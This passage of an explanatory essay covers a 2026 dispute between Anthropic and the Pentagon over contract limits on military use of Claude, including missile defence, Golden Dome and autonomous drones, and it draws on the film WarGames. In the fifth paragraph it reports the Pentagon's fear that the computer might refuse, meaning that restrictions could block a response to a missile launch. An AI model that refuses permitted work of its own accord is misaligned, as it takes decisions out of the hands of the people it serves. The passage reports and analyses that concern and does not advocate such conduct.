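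Anthropic disputed this account. Its spokesperson told NBC News that every version of the contract it had proposed would have let its models support missile defence (*Anthropic offered Pentagon the ability to use AI systems for missile defense*). If that is true, no phone call would have been needed. The contract drafts could settle the matter, but the public has only the two sides' descriptions of them.

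Michael presumably chose this scenario because it is a difficult case for a ban on autonomous weapons. There is so little time that a person might be too slow, and the target is a warhead with nobody inside. A system that found and destroyed the warhead without further human action would fit the usual definition of an autonomous weapon, yet many people who oppose such weapons would want it to fire. But the scenario is little help in judging drones that choose human targets, and it is not clear why anyone would use a language model to guide an interceptor. The scenario also falls outside every rule in the table above, because shooting down a nuclear missile is not a decision to use one.

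Michael later said the quarrel grew out of a debate about AI in Golden Dome, President Trump's planned missile defence system, which would be partly space-based. The Republic reports that he came to see Anthropic's restrictions as an irrational obstacle as the military tried to give more autonomy to swarms of armed drones and other machines. Cotton had said in 2024 that he hoped America's rivals would not let a WOPR decide on the use of conventional weapons. Michael wanted the United States to keep up with rivals, such as China, that might do something similar.

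Some commentators asked whether anyone in the government had seen the films. The German edition of Rolling Stone ran an article titled *Hat niemand „WarGames“ gesehen?* ("Has nobody seen *WarGames*?"). It suggests that defence secretary Pete Hegseth and the people around him must have stopped watching after the first 15 minutes, just after McKittrick complains that the only trouble with the missile crews is that they are human. The article also interprets Anthropic's limit on autonomous weapons as a refusal to let AI control the whole arsenal, including nuclear weapons. However, Amodei's statement, as the article quotes it, does not mention nuclear weapons, and there is no public evidence that the Pentagon wanted Claude to launch any.

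The film fits the dispute better with the roles reversed. McKittrick replaces the missile crews because they might refuse to launch, and he expects a computer to obey. In 2026 the Pentagon feared that the computer might refuse. A senior official told NBC News that the two sides had discussed whether Anthropic's restrictions could block an American response to a missile launch, and that the department did not want to depend on a private company to lift them.

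The government announced that it would remove Anthropic from the Pentagon's supply chains and cancel its agreements with the company, DW reported. By then, the military relied on Claude more than its leaders had known. Ma (2026) describes the alarm that Michael, a top Pentagon official, felt at the thought of losing access to Anthropic when defense leaders realized how indispensable it had become.
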